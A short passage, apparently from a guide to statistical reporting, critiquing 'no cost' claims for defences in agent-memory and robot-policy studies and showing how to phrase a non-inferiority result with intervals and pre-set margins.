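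Bhowmik's study of agent memory is careful overall but overstates one result. For the reranker, Bhowmik reports "no detectable cost" and gives the interval. Four answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right (McNemar p = 0.75). But for the 55 questions that the agent should decline to answer, Bhowmik claims "no cost from any defense" because every p-value was at least 0.50. A defence that spoiled 5% of such answers would still have a 6% chance of spoiling none of the 55.

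### Rewriting an overclaim

The claim that the robot defence preserves clean task performance could become:

> OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of 400 clean LIBERO episodes with the defence and 68.0% of 400 without it. The difference was 0.0 percentage points (90% interval −5.4 to +5.4, treating episodes as independent and unpaired). We fixed no margin in advance, and these data support non-inferiority only for margins above 5.4 points.

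The sentence names the baseline (OpenVLA without the defence) and the unit (the episode), so readers can see that the result covers one trained model in simulation. If the team had fixed a 2-point margin beforehand, the sentence would end instead with "this result does not establish non-inferiority at our planned margin of 2 points".
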